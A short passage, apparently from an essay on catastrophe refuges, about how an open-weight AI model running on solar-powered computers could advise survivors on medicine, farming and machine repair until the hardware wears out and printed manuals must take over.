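AI could still make refuges more useful after other disasters. An open-weight model running on a few computers with solar panels could advise survivors on medicine, farming and machine repair. But the computers would eventually wear out, and the survivors might be unable to make new chips for generations. They would have to learn from the model while the computers still worked, and keep printed manuals for the people who came after them.
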